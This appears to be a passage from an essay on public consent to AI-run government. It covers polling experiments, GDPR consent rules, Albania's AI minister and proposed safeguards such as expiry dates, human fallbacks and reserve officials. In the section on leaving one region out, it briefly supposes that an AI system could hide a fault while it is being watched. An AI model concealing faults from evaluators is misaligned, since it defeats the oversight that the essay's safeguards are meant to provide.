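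Support for the offer may therefore depend on whether the ballot paper mentions that the ministries will close. Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success", in which early gains win support and people notice the loss of control only later. Their results are compatible with this, though the experiment didn't follow anyone over time or test how large the benefits would have to be to outweigh the drawbacks. Almost any arrangement becomes less popular after people read about its worst feature, and the experiment didn't include a version with a paragraph on what can go wrong with human officials.

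In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, people chose between decision-makers whose performance figures varied over the same range for humans and algorithms. They were 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the human for decisions about crime and 4.3 points more likely for loans. A clearly better algorithm might overcome these small preferences, but choosing who assesses a loan is very different from choosing who makes the law.

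*Artificial fairness?*, a policing experiment, varied both who made a decision and whether it worked. People thought successful decisions were less biased than unsuccessful ones, and the effect was about the same whether an officer or an algorithm had decided. A single success is weak evidence that a decision was unbiased, since a prejudiced officer can still arrest the right person. If people judge procedures this way, an AI system that shortened hospital queues could gain a reputation for fairness without anyone examining how it treats patients.

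AI may also have an advantage with people who lose out from a decision. *For Me or Against Me?* reports six experiments about decisions in organisations. People thought unfavourable decisions fairer when they came from an AI than from a human, because they saw the AI as unemotional. Drawing attention to bias in AI weakened the effect. If this carries over to government, valley residents might resent the closure of their clinic less if an AI, rather than a minister, had chosen it.

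Working under an AI seems to have little effect on people's views of AI in government. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human manager or an algorithm. King's College London reports that the algorithm affected workers' job satisfaction and performance, but not their opinion of using AI in public policy. Factual information did change opinions. Voters may therefore learn less from living with a trial of the system than from what they are told about its results.

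### When compensation lowers support

In the payment experiments on individuals, more money either raised the number who agreed or made no clear difference. In a Swiss study of a community, fewer people agreed when offered money. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, interviewed 305 residents of a part of central Switzerland that was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository. At first, 50.8% said they would accept the repository. When they were then asked the same question with yearly compensation for every resident, 24.6% said they would.

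The sums ranged from $2,175 to $6,525 per person a year, and larger offers did not increase acceptance. When the researchers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person accepted. The researchers found little evidence that people took the money as a sign of danger, and concluded that payment had displaced a sense of civic duty. Residents who would accept an unpleasant facility because the country had to put it somewhere were less willing to accept it for money.

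The 2,000 a year in the invented offer differs somewhat from this payment because it is the benefit the system is supposed to produce, not a reward for accepting it. The comparison fits the valleys better. Some residents might accept losing their clinic for the sake of patients elsewhere but feel insulted by a cheque for 10,000. Raising the sum to win them over could turn them against the plan. That wouldn't make compensation wrong, since people may be owed money for a loss even if it doesn't make them more willing to agree.

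The Swiss figures come from a survey. The village at the centre of the plan later supported a repository that came with annual payments, but voters across the canton blocked the project in 1995 and 2002.

### AI in office

Governments have begun to give AI public roles without first asking the public. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a chatbot called Diella minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's public services website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, to keep them free of corruption. He announced the appointment four months after an election, and the opposition called it unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating the virtual minister and for how it worked. Giving tender decisions to software does little to prevent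 corruption among the people who build and buy it, and in December 2025 a court put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into rigged tenders.

The United Arab Emirates chose a more modest role for AI, at least formally. In 2025 it announced that its National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The government didn't hold a vote on this either, and most residents are foreigners, who can't vote.

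In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, on a promise to let AI guide the city's policy. About 4,000 people voted for him. In 2022, the "AI mayor" received only 516 votes, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. AI became far more capable in those four years, so better technology doesn't automatically bring more support. But the result can't show whether voters had turned against AI or just against an unlikely candidate.

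### Acceptance and legitimacy

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* explains why even 80% support for the offer in the next poll wouldn't settle whether the system had a right to rule. Social scientists, following Max Weber, often call an institution legitimate if the public believes it is. Philosophers usually mean that its power meets certain moral conditions, whatever the public believes. If belief were all that mattered, a citizen who wondered whether the system was legitimate could only ask her neighbours, who could base their answers only on one another's opinions.

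People can approve of any institution more than it deserves. Enron and Wells Fargo had good reputations until their misconduct became public. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* gives several reasons to expect a wider gap between approval and merit with automated systems. People become reluctant to re-examine an institution once it is part of their daily lives. Automated decisions look objective, which makes them seem permissible, and companies often keep secret how the systems work. By the tenth year of the invented system, all of this would make people more likely to approve of it, whether or not it deserved approval.

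How a decision is presented can also raise approval. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) showed 181 people policy decisions that went against their own preferences. Some could explore a display that combined predicted public support with other participants' personal experiences, which an AI interviewer had collected. Those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate than those who didn't. Learning why others disagree is a good reason to resent a defeat less, so this needn't be manipulation. But someone who refused a policy before using the display hasn't consented to it just by seeing it as more legitimate afterwards.

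Public opinion still matters. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* treats it as a rough guide to whether an institution meets the moral conditions, and as a source of pressure on institutions that don't. A favourable poll can't show that people have consented, but a poll in which two thirds say AI should never make the rules is decent evidence that they haven't, and makes it hard to claim that everyone would agree if asked.

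In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The public would therefore have to give its support before development, when refusing is easiest.

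The statement doesn't specify whose support would count, how much would be enough or how long it would have to last. If 60% support in a single poll were enough, a company could meet the condition with a good advertising campaign and a well-timed survey, which the signatories presumably didn't intend.

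## What would keep refusal possible?

A poll can record that people have turned against an AI system, but it doesn't give them an alternative. Polls also offer only broad indicators of what the public wants from AI regulation, according to Frazier's *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026). To refuse in practice, a patient needs a person who can decide her case, and a country needs officials who can write a budget. Keeping these people available costs money, and if the system is as good as its developer promises, some safeguards will also lead to deaths that it would have prevented.

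### Refusing without a penalty

Consent is suspect when the person asking for it has attached a penalty to refusing. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is meant to prevent this. It requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Under its preamble, consent is unlikely to be free when the two sides are very unequal, for example when one is a public authority. European governments therefore usually rely on legislation rather than each citizen's consent when they handle personal data. Companies often rely on consent, and a long dispute with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how a company can offer a way to refuse that few people will take.

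In November 2023 Meta asked its European users to either let it use their personal data for advertising or pay a monthly subscription to see no ads. *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says this broke the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. Under the Act, a platform that wants consent to combine people's data must also offer them an equivalent service that uses less of it. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because users had no genuine choice, Euronews (2026) reports. The decision covered only March to November 2024 because Meta added an option with less personalised ads that November, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*.

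Users could find that option only after making the first choice, and they then saw a screen telling them they were "all set". BEUC thinks most of them stopped there. Meta promised a more effective choice from January 2026, and the European Commission welcomed the promise in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). When BEUC tested the new version, the misleading screen was gone. But the third option still came later than the other two, and ad breaks still interrupted people who chose it.

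No court has yet settled whether the current version is lawful. The latest judgment in Meta's wider dispute with the Commission concerned which of Meta's services the Act covers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper*, 2026). On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the Court of Justice, gave her opinion in a related case about Facebook's old slogan that it "is and remains free". She concluded that people who hand over data for commercial use are paying, so Meta can't call the service free. Her opinion doesn't bind the judges, who will rule later (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A social network is not free when you pay with your data*, 2026), and it concerns advertising claims, not whether users' consent is valid. By the same reasoning, though, a campaign shouldn't call the AI system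 free just because nobody's taxes go up, when the country would give up its ministries in exchange.

The privacy group noyb, which campaigns against "consent or pay", commissioned the *‘Pay or Okay’ study* (2025). It reports that about two in ten people agreed to data collection when asked openly, but about nine in ten consented when the only alternative was to pay. When the researchers added a third option, advertising without tracking, seven in ten chose it, leaving at most three in ten who consented. Nobody in the study paid real money, but the drop is large. A 96% vote for the AI system could likewise reflect a missing option if the ballot didn't let people choose to keep the ministries and have the system advise them.

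People may also need to refuse part of an offer. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, asks for specific choices instead of all-or-nothing ones, according to PPC Land's *Consent or Pay models must give users real choice*. In August 2025 an Austrian court found that the newspaper *Der Standard* had broken the GDPR by making readers accept several uses of their data together. The court didn't declare "consent or pay" itself illegal, as MLex's *‘Pay or OK’ model of Der Standard partially violates EU’s GDPR* (2025) notes. If choices must be specific, a single question covering health, tax and transport is too broad, since a voter may want the AI system to run the trains but not the hospitals.

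An equivalent alternative costs money to provide, so the provider has a reason to let it get worse. Meta earns less from people who share less data. Similarly, a government that saved money on every patient who used the AI system would be tempted to let the human service become slow.

### A decision made by a person

A human fallback protects people whom the system has misjudged. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists exceptions for automated decisions that the person expressly consents to, that a contract requires or that the law authorises. Suitable safeguards, which may include human intervention, must then be in place. The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most here,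 because a parliament that installed the AI system by statute could authorise its decisions in the same statute. A claimant would then keep only the safeguards that the statute gave her.

Britain has replaced Article 22 with its own rules, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*). An official who approves 400 refusals a day has little meaningful involvement in them.

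For benefits claims, a real fallback needs few staff in ordinary times. Suppose the invented country handles 500,000 claims a year and 3% of claimants ask for a person. At three hours a case, that is 45,000 hours of work, or about 30 officials working 1,500 hours a year each. But if news of a fault led 40% to ask, those officials would need over thirteen years to clear the queue. Delay can also penalize claimants who ask for a person. If the system decides in a day and a person takes four months, a claimant who can't pay her rent will accept the system's decision.

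Removing human checks can cost more than keeping them. In 2016, Australia removed most human checks from its welfare debt notices, using software much simpler than today's AI. In 2020, it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

This kind of opt-out works for individual claims because an official can decide one woman's case without changing anyone else's. If the system refuses her a new hip, a doctor reviewing the decision may find that it misread her X-ray, but he can't pay for operations already cut from the budget. A right to a human decision protects people from mistakes in applying a policy, but not from a bad policy, which needs a remedy that the whole country can use.

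### What a country may delegate

Voters who approve a broad offer may not know which powers they have given away. American administrative law limits this problem for human agencies, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* draws lessons from that law. The paper is about using AI to help govern AI, but legislators face the same difficulty with any expert body, because it knows more than they do and may want something different.

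Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit if it hands over a question of major importance. The agency must also give the reasons it actually acted on, not plausible ones it thought of later. A judge who can't assess the science can still check whether the agency considered the evidence. The paper suggests keeping some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, for people or at least under close human direction.

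In the invented country, parliament could tell the system to minimise deaths within a fixed budget while keeping everyone within an hour of an emergency ward. The system would work out the staffing. "Run the health service well" would be a poor instruction by comparison, because parliament would not have decided how to weigh distance against lives.

American experience suggests that a general principle won't restrain much by itself. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for giving agencies too little guidance in only one year, 1935, and has since accepted instructions as vague as acting in the public interest. A list of reserved decisions is harder to interpret loosely. Parliament could bar the system from closing a hospital, creating a tax or changing its own powers. Such a list slows down decisions that the system might make better than Parliament, and it can miss other ways of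 reaching the same result, such as no longer sending patients to a hospital that the system can't close.

### Leaving one region out

Nobody can be well informed about a system that no country has used. Staged delegation addresses this by giving the system one area of policy at a time and keeping at least one region under human administration for comparison. Mexico did something similar with Progresa, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school and had health checks. In 1998 it started in 320 randomly chosen villages, while 186 others waited about a year and a half. The comparison showed that Progresa kept more children in school, and the programme survived a change of ruling party in 2000.

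Suppose a region of one million people normally has 4,000 hospital deaths a year, and the system would prevent 400 of them. Chance would move the yearly total by around 63 (the square root of 4,000), so a difference of 400 would be clear within a year. Regions differ in age and wealth, so researchers would have to compare each with its own past. They would still miss a fault that takes a decade to appear, or one that the system hides while people are watching.

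If the system worked, the comparison would result in those 400 deaths a year. Letting officials in the region use the system as an adviser would reduce that to 50, on the earlier assumption that advice alone would prevent 3,500 of the 4,000 deaths nationally. Voters would also learn whether letting the system decide is any better than letting it advise, which is the choice they face.

Choosing the comparison region at random gives better evidence, but letting regions volunteer respects more people's wishes. If the remote valleys kept their human administrators because they had asked to, their results would provide little evidence about the capital. The government also has a motive to make the comparison region look bad by moving that region's best officials elsewhere, so parliament should fix the region's budget and staffing in advance.

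### Authority that runs out

Today's voters can't consent for people who will live under the system in forty years. An expiry date returns authority to human officials unless voters or parliament renew the system's mandate, so the system can't continue by default.

Governments have often passed temporary laws in emergencies, but only some of these laws have expired. After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, the British parliament passed a terrorism law with "temporary provisions" in its name that was due to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001. But the US Congress let three surveillance powers from the Patriot Act and later laws lapse in March 2020 and didn't restore them.

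Renewing the system's authority becomes a formality when letting it lapse would be a disaster. Few members of parliament would vote to end the system if no one could then pay the hospitals. Staggered expiry dates would help, because if authority over transport ran out in year four, tax in year five and health in year six, officials would never have to take back everything at once.

A short contract also costs more. If the developer needs to recover an investment of 5 billion, it must charge each of the ten million residents 100 a year over five years, compared with 20 a year over twenty-five (ignoring interest). The extra 80 is small compared with a gain of 2,000, but a developer whose contract might not be renewed might demand more.

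### Asking twice

A single vote may reflect an opinion that most people hold for only a few months. Sweden requires its parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Australia requires a majority of voters nationally and in most states, and its voters have approved only 8 of 45 proposed amendments.

Suppose considered support for the AI system is 48%, but campaigns and events push results up or down with a standard deviation of 4 points. The proposal then has a 31% chance of winning one vote and about a 10% chance of winning two independent ones. If considered support were 60%, it would have a 99% chance of winning both. Requiring two votes therefore filters out many lucky wins and rarely blocks a proposal with clear majority support. It helps less if campaigns use the same chatbots before both votes, because the results are then less independent.

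A government could also keep asking until it gets a yes. At 48% support, it would have an 84% chance of winning at least once in five attempts. Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it sixteen months later. They had new assurances by then, but nobody proposed a third vote to check whether the yes would last.

A supermajority rule, requiring perhaps 60%, would stop an offer if chatbots had temporarily raised support for it to 56%. It would also let 41% of voters block something that would save lives. This bias towards the existing arrangement is easier to defend when one decision is much harder to reverse than the other, so the rule should apply to giving the system more authority but not to taking authority back. If leaving also needed 60%, the system would stay in power even if 59% of voters wanted to end it.

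### People who could still do the job

None of these votes matters if no one can replace the system. The invented country has 5,000 trained officials and needs at least 1,500. If nobody replaced those who left, the number would drop below 1,500 in the twelfth year. To keep 1,500, the country would have to recruit about 150 a year. If each official cost 60,000 a year, the reserve would cost 90 million a year, or 9 per resident.

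Paying officials' salaries is easier than preserving their skills, because people lose skills they don't use. In 2025, researchers reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The researchers hadn't assigned doctors to use AI at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. Officials who only watched an AI system for ten years would have had far less practice than these doctors.

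A right of exit that nobody exercises will therefore decay, and the best way to prevent this is to exercise a small part of it regularly. Each year the reserve could run one region's services for a month without the system. If the system prevents 4,000 deaths a year nationally, a month without it in a tenth of the country would lead to about 33 more deaths. Practising on tax and transport, or on last year's hospital data, would lead to fewer deaths but teach less. Officials also need records, since they can't take over a budget without knowing what the system has promised to suppliers.

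These exercises can become a formality if officials know the date months ahead and spend the month following a plan that the system wrote. An auditor could guard against this by choosing the month without warning, forbidding such plans and publishing the results. Institutions can also recover lost skills while someone is still able to teach them. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, after a gap of almost two decades, partly because it worried about attacks on electronic systems.

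### The case for saying no

Voters may hear about the offer mainly from people who want it to pass. The obvious remedy is independent advice, but independent experts can also leave out a side of the argument. *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes the political scientist Eoin O'Malley on an Irish assembly that considered the country's electoral system. The assembly's experts all favoured keeping the system, so members debated its flaws less than they should have. In an earlier experiment, O'Malley and others found that members of a citizens' jury tended to follow the experts when the experts agreed.

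Advisers should therefore have a duty to publish the strongest case for refusing, even if most of them would vote yes. They would need money and access to the developer's tests. They would also need the power to add an option to the ballot, because the best argument for refusing is often that something better is available. Oregon has tried a version of this with its Citizens' Initiative Review, which brought together about twenty randomly chosen voters for several days to question both sides of a ballot measure. The state printed their findings in its official voters' pamphlet.

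If refusing is foolish, giving both sides equal space could make a weak case look strong. The advisers could reduce this danger by saying which of their objections rest on evidence and which on mere possibility. People who argue against the offer only because it is their job may do so half-heartedly, so it would be better to recruit some who believe what they are saying.

Rival AI systems could help find faults that human advisers miss. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore suggests that models in dialogue could leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, which a single model wouldn't. But she notes that a few companies would still control the models. She also cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 leading models, whose values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries.

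Extra AI advisers are much less useful if they tend to miss the same faults. If each of three models has a 10% chance of missing a fault, and they fail independently, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. If 8 of those 10 percentage points come from something common to their training, all three will miss it about 8% of the time, which is only slightly better than one model alone.

### If the system is good

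A defender of the offer can correctly object that, if the system works, safeguards will lead to deaths it would have prevented. How many depends on the design. In the examples above, a comparison region that uses the system as an adviser would mean 50 more deaths a year, and a month's practice elsewhere would mean another 33. Repeated votes needn't add a year's delay, since voters could first approve a stage that is easy to reverse and later decide whether to go further.

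Eighty-three deaths a year is 830 over ten years. With a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault, these two safeguards save lives on average if they would prevent a disaster that kills more than 4,150 people (830 ÷ 0.2). This assumes that the safeguards would reveal the fault and make it possible to leave, which no one can promise.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they give some patients the old treatment. They usually justify it because experts don't yet know which treatment is better, and they stop the trial early if the answer becomes clear. A country could end the comparison the same way. The yearly practice is harder to defend after thirty good years, because people would still be dying to preserve a way out that nobody had needed. Voters who continued it would have to believe either that a fault was still possible or that being able to govern themselves was worth some deaths.

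### If rivals don't wait

Another objection is that a country with safeguards will fall behind countries without them. Most of the safeguards let the system start work at once, so a country that adopts them loses much less than one that refuses the system. The danger is greater if the safeguards also slow growth. If two neighbours start at the same level and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 2.5%, the first will be about a tenth richer after twenty years. Many people in the slower country would accept that gap in return for a working exit, but they might not if the neighbour was hostile and spent the extra income on weapons.

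In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, addressed a similar fear about the race to build advanced AI. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compares the race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter chases a hare only if he expects the others to give up.

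Suppose holding back together is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever the other does, and holding back alone is worth nothing. A country should then hold back only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will too. Landemore and Tang conclude that the countries need assurance, not a world government to force them. Inspectors could check what AI companies are doing, but they can't reassure a rival government if the companies hired them. So Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of both companies and governments, as a witness that every side could believe.

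The argument depends on those payoffs. If racing ahead alone were worth 5, a country would do better by racing even if it were certain its rival would hold back. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. A government that expects its lead to be permanent, or doubts the danger, will disagree, and an assembly can't change its mind by reassuring it.

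It is also unclear how well such an assembly would represent the world. Citizens of a dictatorship may not be free to contradict their government, and nobody can vote members out if they decide badly. In her August essay, Landemore proposes reaching a global assembly through two faster stages, an online consultation run by AI and then online discussions among people. She admits that participants in the first stage may not be representative of humanity. That stage would also depend on the companies whose products it was judging. The result would not be legally enforceable, but she hopes it would gain influence as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, which took decades.

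An early verdict could also stay in use after it is out of date. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was important and climate change could wait. Governments could then have quoted that conclusion for years. Participation may also change nothing. Two contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warn that online platforms can attract a lot of engagement without giving people real influence.

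Assemblies look more promising when they have a definite job. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that they are good at setting values and at judging afterwards whether institutions respected those values, but not at diagnosing technical failures. They would be too slow in an emergency, though they could agree beforehand on what officials may do. In the invented country, an assembly could draw up the options for the ballot and later review how the system had used its powers. Ireland's assembly on abortion worked roughly this way. It made recommendations, and voters decided in the 2018 referendum.

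### The offer redesigned

With these safeguards, the government could put a different offer to the ten million.

| | Original offer | Redesigned offer |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Accept or refuse | Keep the ministries, add the system as an adviser, or let it decide under review |
| Scope | Health, tax and transport together | A separate answer for each, with a list of decisions reserved for parliament |
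| Start | Everywhere at once | Everywhere except one region, where the system only advises |
| Duration | No end date | Four to six years, then human control unless voters renew |
| Majority | More than half | 60% to give the system authority, half to take it back |
| Human capacity | Ministries close within five years | 1,500 officials, with a month's practice each year |
| Individual cases | The system decides | A person decides on request, within the same time limit |
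| Advice | The developer's forecast | Independent advisers, who must publish the best case for refusing |
| The valleys | Clinics and railway lines close | They stay open until residents vote to give them up |

The reserve of officials would cost each resident 9 a year, and the shorter contract would cost 80. The month's practice would reduce the average gain by about 17, and the comparison region would reduce it by at most 200. That leaves roughly 1,700 of the original 2,000, before paying for the advisers and the valley services. Keeping an exit would therefore use up less of the benefit than the one-fifth assumed in the two-period example.

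People in the valleys would no longer lose their clinics for everyone else's benefit, and a voter who wanted better hospitals could get them without closing the ministries. But someone in the capital who voted no would still live under the system if it won. She could try to end it at the next vote, which the original offer didn't allow, but she couldn't veto it. Residents of the comparison region might not have agreed to their part either, and some would die because of it.

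The voters would still know less than they need to. If a cut in cancer screening starts to cause deaths after eight years, they would renew the system's authority over health in year six without any sign of the harm. Most wouldn't read the contract, so they would trust the advisers and the assembly to have read it. By the third renewal, the youngest voters would remember little or nothing of life without the system, except from a month of practice in their own region.

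A later parliament could also remove the safeguards. Writing them into the constitution would make this harder, but it would also commit later generations to paying for them. Even then, a finance minister looking for savings could keep the 150 posts unfilled each year, and patients would not notice until the country tried to leave.
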